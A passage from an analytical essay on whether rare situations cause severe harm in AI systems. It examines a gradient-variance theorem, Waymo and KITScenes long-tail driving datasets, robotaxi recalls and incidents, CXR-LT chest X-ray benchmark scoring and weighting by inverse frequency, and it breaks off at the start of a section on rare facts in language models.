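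Their main result concerns how neural networks learn. At each training step, an algorithm averages over a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. Liu and Feng suppose that ordinary examples add only random noise that averages to zero, and that the whole signal comes from the critical examples.

In a simple model, each ordinary example pushes a parameter up or down by 1 at random, while each critical example always pushes it up by 1. If one example in 1,000 is critical, a batch of 1,000 has a critical push of about 1, while the random pushes typically add up to about 32, either up or down. The critical push doesn't match the random one in size until the batch has about a million examples. If the algorithm could set the ordinary pushes to zero, a batch of about 1,000 would be enough.

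Liu and Feng prove that both estimates have the same average and that the one using all the data never has the lower variance. If the squared size of a push is also unrelated to whether the example is critical, as it is here, its variance is at least 1/ρ times the other's, where ρ is the critical share of the data. With one critical example in a million, that is a factor of a million. Liu and Feng say the variance grows "exponentially" with rarity, but they measure rarity by the number of zeros, which is 3 for one in a thousand and 6 for one in a million. Halving the share of critical examples doubles the factor.

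The result supports their claim about shape only for this problem. Surprises are equally rare in Koopman's two fleets, so ρ and the variance factor can be the same for both. Yet a billion miles of testing and fixing eliminates the surprises in one fleet and barely changes the other, because the effect of testing and fixing depends on how surprises are spread across kinds.

The spread would matter less if a car could apply what it learned from one surprise to others. Liu and Feng propose better generalisation as one remedy. If each fix covered 1,000 related kinds of surprise, the 100,000 kinds would form 100 groups, and each group would turn up once every 100 million miles. The fleet with 100,000 kinds would then be as easy to fix as the other one.

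Liu and Feng account for severity by choosing dangerous events as their critical examples. The theorem itself contains no measure of loss and would be equally true if those examples were harmless. Their 2022 preprint explains that, to train a car to crash less, the critical set should include near misses as well as crashes, so that the algorithm also learns from successful escapes. They do not infer danger from rarity, which is the mistake in the 2021 safety agenda's sentence about stop signs.

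But they can't rank the dangerous events by severity. When the aim is to reduce the crash rate, a scraped bumper and a fatal collision each count as one crash. A developer could train the car to reduce the total loss, so that the gradient depends on the loss from each crash. If those losses had a tail index of 2 or less, discarding the ordinary miles would no longer solve the problem, because the gradient estimate would have infinite variance even on the critical data alone.

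## Robotaxi data: unusual road situations and the harm that followed

Koopman's fleets and Liu and Feng's batches of training data are hypothetical, but robotaxi companies now have real records. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published thousands of unusual road scenes and reported several kinds of failure to regulators. The scenes give some idea of how rare a situation is and the reports show who got hurt, so together they allow a partial check on whether rare situations lead to severe harm.

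### How Waymo selects long-tail scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 scenes, each 20 seconds long, from Waymo's driving logs. Researchers use it to test end-to-end systems, which learn to turn camera images directly into a driving path.

Waymo's staff searched the logs for these scenes with a mixture of rules and AI models. They sorted scenes into 11 groups, including construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles, and wrote criteria for each. A scene qualifies if, for example, a cyclist loses control nearby, a uniformed person directs traffic, or the car has to get past an open car door on a narrow road. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the original miles.

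Xu and colleagues give the frequency of long-tail scenes as 0.03%, which is the share of miles that all the selected scenes take up together, or about one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. The share depends on the selection criteria, which Waymo's staff wrote before measuring how much driving met them. For instance, the criteria cover groups of cyclists, and counting every cyclist would have produced a larger share.

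This tail is much smaller than the one in the Zipf example, where the 900 rarest of 1,000 categories made up 31% of inputs. Ignoring that many inputs would produce a poor model by any measure, whereas a developer could ignore 0.03% of miles with hardly any change in the car's average performance. Those miles must therefore matter because of the harm that failures there could do.

Some of Waymo's criteria select dangerous scenes, such as those with debris that could damage the car or a pedestrian whom the car must brake hard to avoid. Others select odd or difficult scenes, such as those with cable cars or animals on the road. Because Waymo selected some scenes for their danger, a high proportion of dangerous scenes in the dataset would not show that unusual scenes are generally dangerous.

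### A rarity score that includes risk

Xu and colleagues also wanted to show that their Waymo scenes are rarer than those in other datasets, so they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, front-camera images from each dataset's test scenes and asked it for a "rarity score" from 0 to 100. The prompt, which they describe but do not print, set out four tiers of rarity "based on complexity, risk, and long-tail factors" and required the model to list the rare factors and explain its reasoning. Waymo's scenes scored highest throughout, and the top tenth averaged about 93.

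The scores show that Gemini rated Waymo's scenes as more unusual, more complicated or riskier than the others, or some combination of these, but they don't separate the three. If the score were a simple average of rarity, complexity and risk, each out of 100, a harmless oddity rated 90, 60 and 0 would score 50, and so would an everyday danger rated 10, 60 and 80.

The score is Gemini's rating of how rare a scene looks, not a count of how often such scenes occur, and it may be wrong for sights that are common in one city and unknown in another. The 0.03% figure was measured, but only from Waymo's own logs.

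The rarity score would be especially misleading as a way to test whether rarer scenes are more dangerous. Scenes with high scores would tend to be risky partly because risk itself raises the score. A useful test would need separate ratings for frequency and danger.

### Night driving as long-tail data

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) includes much more ordinary driving in the long tail. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe and in other parts of south-west Germany. The researchers picked some scenes because of accidents, road closures, roadworks or bad weather.

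For other scenes, they used a rank-frequency plot of nuScenes, an older dataset from Boston and Singapore. They started with the most common category, worked down until they had covered 80% of the data, and classed the rest as long-tail. About 88% of nuScenes takes place in daylight, so night driving counts as long-tail. Driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres, so overtaking and changing lanes count too.

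Night driving makes up about 12% of nuScenes, so it is roughly 400 times as common there as all of Waymo's long-tail scenes combined are in Waymo's logs. (The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of scenes and the other a share of miles.) A model could therefore do well on one "long-tail" benchmark and badly on the other.

The cut-off also makes rarity depend on the reference dataset. The KITScenes recordings include overtaking at more than 100 km/h, whereas the cars in nuScenes never exceed about 60 km/h. On a German motorway, 100 km/h is an ordinary speed. This kind of rarity is close to Koopman's definition of an edge case as something under-represented in the training data, except that a given model may have been trained on a different dataset.

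The 80% rule does not measure danger. Fast overtaking probably causes worse crashes than driving in town, since a car has 2.8 times as much kinetic energy at 100 km/h as at 60 km/h. But that difference comes from the car's speed and would be the same however common overtaking was in the reference data.

### Why the benchmark scores do not measure severity

Neither dataset records how bad a failure would be. For WOD-E2E, trained raters score three possible paths for the car in each scene. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety violation, a traffic offence or a slow reaction, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. Under the basic rules, a path loses the same 2 points for a near miss as for a collision.

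A model's path gets the same score as a rated path if it stays close enough to that path, and a lower score if it strays, but never less than 4. This minimum hides the worst failures in the average. Suppose one model scores 8 on 99 scenes and 4 on the hundredth, where it drives into a crowd. Its average is 7.96, higher than that of a model that scores 7.9 on every scene. The entries that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail range from 7.54 to 7.99, so a gap of 0.06 can change the ranking.

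Wagner and colleagues give crashes a score of 0, whether the car hits a traffic sign, a building or the car in front. Leaving the road without crashing scores 1. A plan that matches none of the scene's three reference paths usually scores 3.5, minus any deduction for discomfort. This could include a plan that would hit somebody, if nobody had labelled that route as a crash.

Their main result is that models' planned paths in unusual scenes often don't match their stated actions. They tested ten models and found at least one mismatch in 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. In one example, the model's output states that part of its lane is closed ahead and that it should slow down and steer left, but its planned path continues straight at the same speed. For eight of the ten models, carrying out the stated actions would have improved the driving. A failure in a rare scene therefore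 doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the scene.

### Four incidents

Regulators' files and news reports contain more information about harm. The table compares four incidents, one of which involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled.

| Incident | How unusual the situation was | Cars affected | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | ordinary on school days | 3,067 had the fault | none |
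| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | rare, and affecting much of the city at once | many Waymo cars on the same day | none reported |
| Waymo cars entering a closed freeway, November 2026 | uncommon per mile, but routine for a large fleet | three on one day; 4,488 recalled | none, according to Waymo |
| Cruise car dragging a pedestrian, October 2023 | very rare | one; 950 recalled | one person, seriously hurt |

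Of these four well-known incidents, only the Cruise collision combined a very unusual situation with a severe injury. The incidents help show what determined the harm in each case, but they can't show how often the two occur together, particularly because unusual or frightening failures attract the most attention.

### School buses: a common sight and a shared fault

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, some cars calculated that they were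 blocking the school bus and moved off to let it through.

These cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. Waymo traced the mistake to a change in its software, and every car with the new release had the same fault. This was therefore a common-cause failure without a rare input, although Koopman would call the mistake an edge case by definition.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations for this behaviour but had caused no collisions. According to the filing, the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That ability may be why the fault, which affected 3,067 cars, injured nobody.

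In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the school-bus incidents under review had happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

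Koopman's calculation assumes that every fix works, so engineers quickly eliminate common kinds of surprise. Here, a very common situation was still causing trouble months after the fix. Either the August release was only part of the cause or the repair was incomplete. In either case, engineers already knew about the failure but had difficulty correcting it, and finding more rare scenes would not have helped much.

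Ordinary situations can also lead to injuries. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Children near a school are a common input, though the way this child entered the road may have been unusual.

### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks count as long-tail scenes in both datasets. They are uncommon per mile, but highway agencies plan many of them in advance, and a fleet of thousands of cars will keep encountering them.

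NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars and lists 13 cases that spring in which a car entered a freeway work zone. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. If the 13 errors had been unrelated and spread randomly over those 38 days, the chance of seven falling on the same day would have been about one in two million. The report also mentions other, undated events, so the true pattern may be less clustered. Still, the obvious explanation is that several cars with the same software met the same kind of closure on the same day.

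Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, described one such ride to a local television station. In *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026), Slade says the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up, while a highway patrol car followed and officers shouted at it to stop.

According to Waymo's filing, some cars failed to recognise the works, and some gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. More training images of cones might solve the first problem, but the second concerns the cars' priorities, as the school-bus fault did. Another filing from that spring, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a similar weakness. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

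Waymo changed the software in June to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow the car inside them. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the entries "recurrent incursions" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

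Both descriptions could be accurate. A failure can be isolated, happening once in a great many miles, and still recur because the fleet drives so far. Its importance for safety depends on how many people it could hurt each time.

*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because of 11 entries into closed lanes. The company reported no collisions or injuries. That is encouraging, but 11 entries is a small sample. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. People often work on foot in closed lanes, so a collision at freeway speed could kill several of them.

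A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. This situation is probably rarer than a closed lane, as is Koopman's example of the worker with a stop sign. It led to a collision, while 11 entries into closed lanes did not, but one collision is far too little evidence to show that the rarer situation is more dangerous.

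### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked other traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote worker. It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that responses were delayed.

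One dark traffic light is a fairly mild problem, but thousands at the same time caused trouble. If a fleet meets 7,000 dark lights on one day of the year and ten on each of the others, the average is only 29 a day. The share of dark lights in a year's driving data would therefore not show how many cars could need help at once.

The power cut was a rare condition that affected many copies of a system at once, as in the earlier common-cause calculation. It caused no reported injuries, mainly because a stationary car does little harm by itself. Stopping limits the damage one car can do, but many cars can still stop at once. The total harm could have been much greater if the stopped cars had blocked ambulances or people fleeing a fire.

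A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. It also notes that a federal advisory committee recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024, about a year before the power cut. Koopman similarly urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. To make such plans, a company has to ask what would happen if most of its cars needed help at the same time, but it does not have to predict every odd scene.

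### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Like many long-tail scenes, this situation was a rare combination of familiar events. Hardly any test would have combined a pedestrian, a collision and a car changing lanes in this order. The error was also severe, because pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision but dangerous when somebody is under the car. A fallback that is safe in most situations may be the wrong choice in a rare one. The Cruise car caused harm by moving, while Waymo's cars caused trouble during the power cut by staying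 where they were.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars. It told regulators that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 270 million miles would have about three to 27 such collisions. This is well within Koopman's range for surprises that testers could easily miss but that passengers would eventually encounter.

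The pedestrian's injuries were severe, but such collisions are more like the shark attacks in Hendrycks's textbook than the forest fires. Twenty-seven collisions like this one would cause roughly 27 times as much harm.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, in part because officials said the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on the company. It stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed and growing competition. In Taleb's terms, General Motors and the pedestrian had different exposures to the same event. The rarity of the scene does little to explain General Motors' loss, which depended on dealings with regulators and investors.

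### What Waymo's crash rate can show

Waymo regularly compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. According to Potter, the company's latest figures are 82% fewer crashes that cause injury and 95% fewer serious crashes. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the injury comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

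This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer ordinary injury crashes than comparable human drivers would be. The difference is too large, and the mileage too great, for chance to explain it. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well its human benchmark matches where and in what conditions its cars drive.

If both percentages are right, Waymo's cars have 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers and 5% as many serious ones, so the proportion of their injury crashes that are serious would be about 72% lower. This is evidence against a worry that arose with nuclear accidents, that safety work might remove small accidents and leave the large ones. But serious crashes are much rarer, so the 95% figure is less certain.

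If injury crashes involving Waymo's cars were as harmful on average as those involving human drivers, the company would also have reduced the total harm from these crashes by 82%. The average harm from Waymo's crashes would have to be more than five times as great as that from human drivers' crashes to cancel out the improvement. The lower proportion of serious crashes makes this unlikely for the crashes that have happened so far.

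Deaths are harder to compare. At the 2016 American rate of one death every 85 million miles, 270 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet with that rate would still have a 17% chance of recording one death or none. The national rate also includes many deaths on fast rural roads, which differ from city streets.

An average over all miles can hide danger in particular situations. Potter notes that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, so most of its miles were probably on slower streets. The injury-crash rate also excludes incidents in which a Waymo car passed a school bus or entered a closed lane without hurting anyone, so that rate alone would not have revealed the failures behind the recalls.

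Waymo could use its driving logs and crash reports to check whether injuries per failure rise as situations become rarer. It can use its search rules to sort the logs into kinds of situation and count how often each occurs, and the crash reports show who was hurt. The company would need to include failures that hurt nobody, because otherwise the rare situations in the sample would be mainly the harmful ones.

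Even that study would provide little evidence about disasters that have not yet happened. If a type of crash never occurs in 270 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a fault that affected the whole fleet killed 50 people once every 500 million miles on average, it would cause one death per 10 million miles, more than eight times the American average. Yet the company would have a 58% chance of driving 270 million miles without such a disaster, and until one happened it could truthfully report an excellent injury-crash rate.

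## Rare findings in chest X-rays: which are dangerous and which are not

Waymo chose some of its long-tail scenes because they were dangerous, so we can't use them to tell whether rarity and danger go together. Chest X-rays allow a cleaner comparison because hospitals can count how often each finding appears, and radiologists can separately judge how quickly it needs treatment. A finding is anything a radiologist notes on the image, such as a tumour, an old fracture or a pacemaker.

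### The CXR-LT challenge

*Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2022), an early benchmark for recognising a long tail of findings on chest X-rays, used two collections of images. The most common category had 6,491 times as many training images as the rarest in one collection, and 4,438 times as many in the other. CXR-LT is a series of public competitions in the same field. Its 2024 edition had 45 findings and more than 377,000 images.

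*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. Teams trained models on 142,928 images and then predicted which of 30 findings (including "normal") were present in each of 1,400 test images. Software took most of the training labels from hospital reports, and radiologists reviewed the test labels.

The images come from *PadChest* (2019), a dataset of 109,931 studies from one Spanish hospital. A study is one examination and may include several images. An enlarged heart appears in 10,527 studies, free air under the diaphragm in 56, and hydropneumothorax, a mixture of air and fluid around a lung, in 29. If the dataset's 170 or so findings were plotted from most to least common, most would lie in the low tail of the plot.

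In the challenge's second task, models had to recognise six findings without any labelled training examples. Dong and colleagues describe these as rare diseases, but one of them, scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine), appears in 5% of the studies, making it about 13 times as common as a collapsed lung. They seem to use "rare" to mean absent from the training labels.

### Scores on common and rare findings

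Dong and colleagues rank the teams by average precision. For each finding, a model sorts the test images from most to least likely to show it. For each image that does show the finding, the scorer calculates what share of the images from the top of the list down to that one show it, then averages these shares. If two images show free air and a model ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, so the average precision is 0.75. A team's final score is the unweighted average over all 30 findings.

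The winning team scored 0.585 and the runner-up 0.483. Their scores by frequency group were as follows.

| Frequency group | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 |
| Medium (1 to 10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Rare (0.1 to 1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 |

The winner did better on very rare findings than on common ones, although Dong and colleagues write that performance "consistently decreases" as findings become less frequent. The runner-up did follow that pattern. Judging by the averages, the very rare group seems to consist of emphysema, azygos lobe, pneumothorax, hydropneumothorax, subcutaneous emphysema and free air under the diaphragm. Four of these appear in more than 0.1% of the studies in *PadChest*, so the groups do not match that dataset's counts. Without these six findings, the winner would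 have averaged 0.525 and the runner-up 0.521.

Almost all of the winner's lead therefore comes from a few images. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection from which the organisers drew the test images. The collection includes ten images of pneumothorax, four of free air, three of subcutaneous emphysema and two of hydropneumothorax, which the organisers had to divide between a development set and the test set. The hydropneumothorax scores are consistent with a single test image, which the winner's model ranked first out of 1,400 and the runner-up's model ranked about 77th. That image accounts for about a third of the gap between the two teams.

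Part of the usual drop in scores on rare findings also comes from rarity itself, so a low score does not by itself prove that the model learned the finding badly. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of all other images. If 10% of images show the finding, about 90% of the model's flags will be right. If 0.1% show it, only about 7% will be right, even though the model distinguishes the two kinds of image equally well.

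### Frequency and urgency

For *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), three chest radiologists sorted 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals by urgency. Their five categories were normal, clinically irrelevant, clinically relevant, urgent and critical. The next table gives their categories for eight findings and the number of studies in *PadChest* that show each one.

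| Finding | Studies | Share of studies | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 10,527 | 9.6% | relevant |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) | 8,593 | 7.8% | urgent |
| Calcified aorta | 1,813 | 1.6% | irrelevant |
| Hiatus hernia (part of the stomach in the chest) | 1,672 | 1.5% | relevant |
| Pneumothorax (air around a lung, which may collapse it) | 440 | 0.40% | critical |
| Subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin) | 190 | 0.17% | critical |
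| Pectus excavatum (sunken breastbone) | 185 | 0.17% | below urgent |
| Pneumoperitoneum (free air under the diaphragm) | 56 | 0.05% | critical |

The three critical findings are all rare. Free air under the diaphragm, for example, often means that the stomach or bowel has a hole in it, and the patient may need surgery within hours. Air under the skin and a sunken breastbone are almost as rare, but neither is an emergency. Pleural effusion is about 150 times as common as free air and is still urgent, since it can be a sign of infection, heart failure or cancer.

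The dataset also includes 14 studies with Chilaiditi's sign, in which a loop of bowel lies between the liver and the diaphragm. It can look like free air but is usually harmless. It is a quarter as common as free air, so a radiologist who judged danger by rarity alone would worry more about Chilaiditi's sign.

In this sample, rarer findings tend to be more urgent, with clear exceptions. The table contains eight findings chosen for contrast, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly rarity and urgency are related. An estimate would require urgency ratings for all 170 findings, ideally from radiologists who didn't know the counts. The frequencies and the ratings also come from different hospitals in different countries.

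Emergencies may be rare on X-rays because brief conditions appear on fewer images than long-lasting ones, even if as many people get them. An enlarged heart may show up on every X-ray a patient has for years, whereas surgeons try to close a hole in the bowel the same day. This difference in duration would produce some link between rarity and urgency, but it has nothing to do with how unusual an image looks to a model.

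Schalekamp and colleagues found critical findings on 19 of their X-rays and urgent ones on 501. If models missed the same share of each, a missed critical finding would have to do about 26 times as much harm as a missed urgent one for the two groups to cause equal harm in total. It might, but the categories don't show whether it does, because they are based on how soon somebody should act rather than how much harm the patient suffers if nobody does. Among the critical findings, a small pneumothorax may heal by itself, and free air can be a harmless result of recent abdominal surgery. An overlooked lung tumour may kill, although it is only "urgent". *PadChest* does not record severity in its labels, even where the radiologist's report describes a finding as "severe" or "minimal".

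A missed finding directly harms one patient, so the losses from single misses do not have a fat tail, and neither do the losses from shark attacks. A model used in hundreds of hospitals might miss free air in all of them, but the patients would arrive a few at a time, not all at once like the robotaxis' calls for help in a power cut.

### What an equal weight for each finding rewards

The winning team's paper, *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), explains that the official score weights all 30 categories equally so that common findings do not dominate it. An enlarged heart counts as much as free air, although 188 times as many studies show it. Wires left in the breastbone after heart surgery also count as much, although Schalekamp and colleagues class them as clinically irrelevant. The score therefore doesn't reflect how many patients have a finding or how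 much a miss would harm them.

The choice of average can greatly change the result. *PadChest* describes a program trained to label reports and tested on 500 sentences. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 when all its decisions were pooled and 0.49 when averaged over labels. The first figure mostly reflects common findings, the second gives rare findings the same weight as common ones, and neither measures harm.

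Weighting every category equally also makes the score depend on how the categories are divided. The challenge treats pneumothorax and hydropneumothorax as two findings, so air around a lung gets two thirtieths of the score. It groups broken ribs, collarbones and upper arms as "fracture", which gets one thirtieth. Splitting fractures into three categories would nearly triple their weight, even if the patients were the same.

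The winning model's lowest score was 0.129, for "mass", a category that includes possible lung tumours. Masses appear in about 0.9% of studies, so they are far from the rarest finding, and Schalekamp and colleagues class them as urgent. The model scored 0.946 on azygos lobe, a harmless variant in which a vein runs through the top of the right lung. This high score offsets the low score for masses in the official average.

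Average precision also measures only how well a model ranks images, but a hospital needs a decision about each one. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how each model did at a fixed threshold, where a finding counted as detected if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5. At that threshold, the winning model detected an average of 30% of the cases of each finding, and the third-placed model detected 51%. A hospital could lower the winner's threshold to catch more cases, but it would also get more false alarms. How far to lower it depends on how harmful a missed case is, which the competition does not measure.

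### Two models and two weightings

Many teams also favoured rare findings during training. *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Sulake, 2026) describes the fifth-placed entry, which weighted mistakes by inverse frequency for the last 40% of training. A mistake on a finding half as common therefore counted twice as much. The winning team used a gentler weighting and also showed its model images with rare findings more often. Under pure inverse-frequency weighting, azygos lobe would get about a third more weight than pneumothorax because it is rarer.

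This can lead to choosing the wrong model. For example, suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 800 show pleural effusion and 20 show a sunken breastbone, roughly the proportions in *PadChest*. Model A misses 80 effusions and 10 sunken breastbones. Model B misses 160 effusions and 2 sunken breastbones. Both raise the same number of false alarms. Each missed effusion causes 10 units of harm, and each missed sunken breastbone causes 1.

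| Weight on each miss | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse frequency (1/800 and 1/20) | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | B |
| Cost (10 and 1) | 800 + 10 = 810 | 1,600 + 2 = 1,602 | A |

Inverse-frequency weighting favours model B, which does almost twice as much harm. The method weights a missed sunken breastbone 40 times as heavily as a missed effusion, only because effusions are 40 times as common.

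Air under the skin is just as rare as a sunken breastbone. If it takes the breastbone's place in this example and missing it does 200 units of harm, model A's misses do 2,800 units of harm in total and model B's do 2,000. B is now the better model, though the inverse-frequency scores haven't changed. B misses 80 more effusions and 8 fewer cases of the rare finding, so it does less harm only if missing the rare finding is more than ten times as harmful as missing an effusion, which the hospital can't determine from frequencies.

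Treating inverse-frequency weights as a measure of harm assumes that harm per error rises exactly as fast as frequency falls. In the worked model with equal error rates, this means b equals s. The tail index is then always below 1, so the average loss would be infinite, which few people who use these weights would want to claim about chest X-rays.

### The case for inverse-frequency weighting

Developers can reply that they do not know how much harm each missed finding causes. The harm depends on the patient's age and other illnesses, whether a doctor would have found the problem anyway, and how well treatment works. A developer who made up harm estimates for 30 findings might do worse than one who used a simple rule that anybody can check.

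Fairness is another argument for detecting rare conditions reliably. Missing all 56 cases of free air in *PadChest* would lower a model's overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, but those patients have as strong a claim to a correct diagnosis as anyone with a common disease. Sulake writes that detecting rare conditions reliably is "just as critical" as identifying common ones, which is reasonable if it means that no group of patients should be ignored.

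These arguments justify making sure that a model learns rare findings and publishing its results for each finding separately. They also justify extra weight in training, if that turns out to help. In Sulake's tests of one network, a training method that favours rare findings raised average precision from 0.32 to 0.42, but F1 fell from 0.32 to 0.27. (The method also demands a wider margin of confidence on rare findings, so the weights may not deserve all the credit.)

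But not knowing how much harm each kind of miss does is a poor reason to judge finished models by their category-averaged scores. Someone without that knowledge would more naturally assume that all misses are equally harmful and count them, which in the example favours model A, with 90 misses against 162. Fairness to patients doesn't require equal weight for each finding either. If the aim is to give everybody a similar chance of a correct diagnosis, developers should look at the findings that a model misses most often, which a good average can hide. Neither argument supports the claim that a model with a higher category-averaged score will do less harm.

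We also know something about how much harm each error does. Dong and colleagues write of "rare but critical" classes, and they could check which ones are critical by asking radiologists to sort the 30 findings by urgency, as Schalekamp and colleagues did. They could then try several harm values for errors at each level of urgency. If the same model came first under all of them, the exact values wouldn't matter.

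Some developers already build systems around urgency. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* describes software that puts X-rays with urgent findings at the top of the radiologist's list. In a simulation, it cut the average delay in reporting critical cases from 11.2 to 2.7 days. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* describes a similar system that cut reporting time from 56 to 11 minutes for critical cases and from 35 to 31 minutes for urgent ones. Shorter delays matter to patients, but they don't by themselves show that lives were saved.

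Schalekamp and colleagues also judged a commercial AI system by the urgency of the findings it missed. At a cautious setting, it classed 314 of the 1,670 X-rays as normal, including four with urgent findings. At the manufacturer's default setting, it classed 753 as normal, including 28 with urgent findings. It classed no X-rays with critical findings as normal at either setting. Results by urgency are more useful to a hospital than an average over findings, but only 19 of the X-rays had critical findings. A system that misses 15% of critical cases on average would have about a 5% chance of catching all 19.

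## Language models: rare facts, rare harmful answers and common conversations

Nobody can sort every question people ask a chatbot by urgency, the way radiologists can sort 30 findings. Language model researchers have mostly measured how often errors happen, or how likely they are. Some study facts that seldom appear in a model's training text, and others study harmful answers that a model seldom gives. But some of the most serious reports of harm concern common kinds of conversation.

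### Rare facts

Language models learn facts from large collections of text, in which some facts appear thousands of times and others once or never. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy varies with this frequency. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

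Questions about rare facts are unlikely to be inherently harder, because people who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few. So the documents seem to explain the difference in accuracy. The document counts are rough, however, since only 33% of the 300 matched documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

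The 25% and 55% figures are for a model from 2022 and would be a poor guide to the accuracy of today's models, but the pattern seems to have lasted. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail on seldom-mentioned knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, because any confident description of one must be invented. Models treat these concepts much as they treat real but rare ones. Chatbots that search the web have an advantage, since Kandpal and colleagues found that a model depends less on its training text when it is given a relevant document.

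### Facts that appear once

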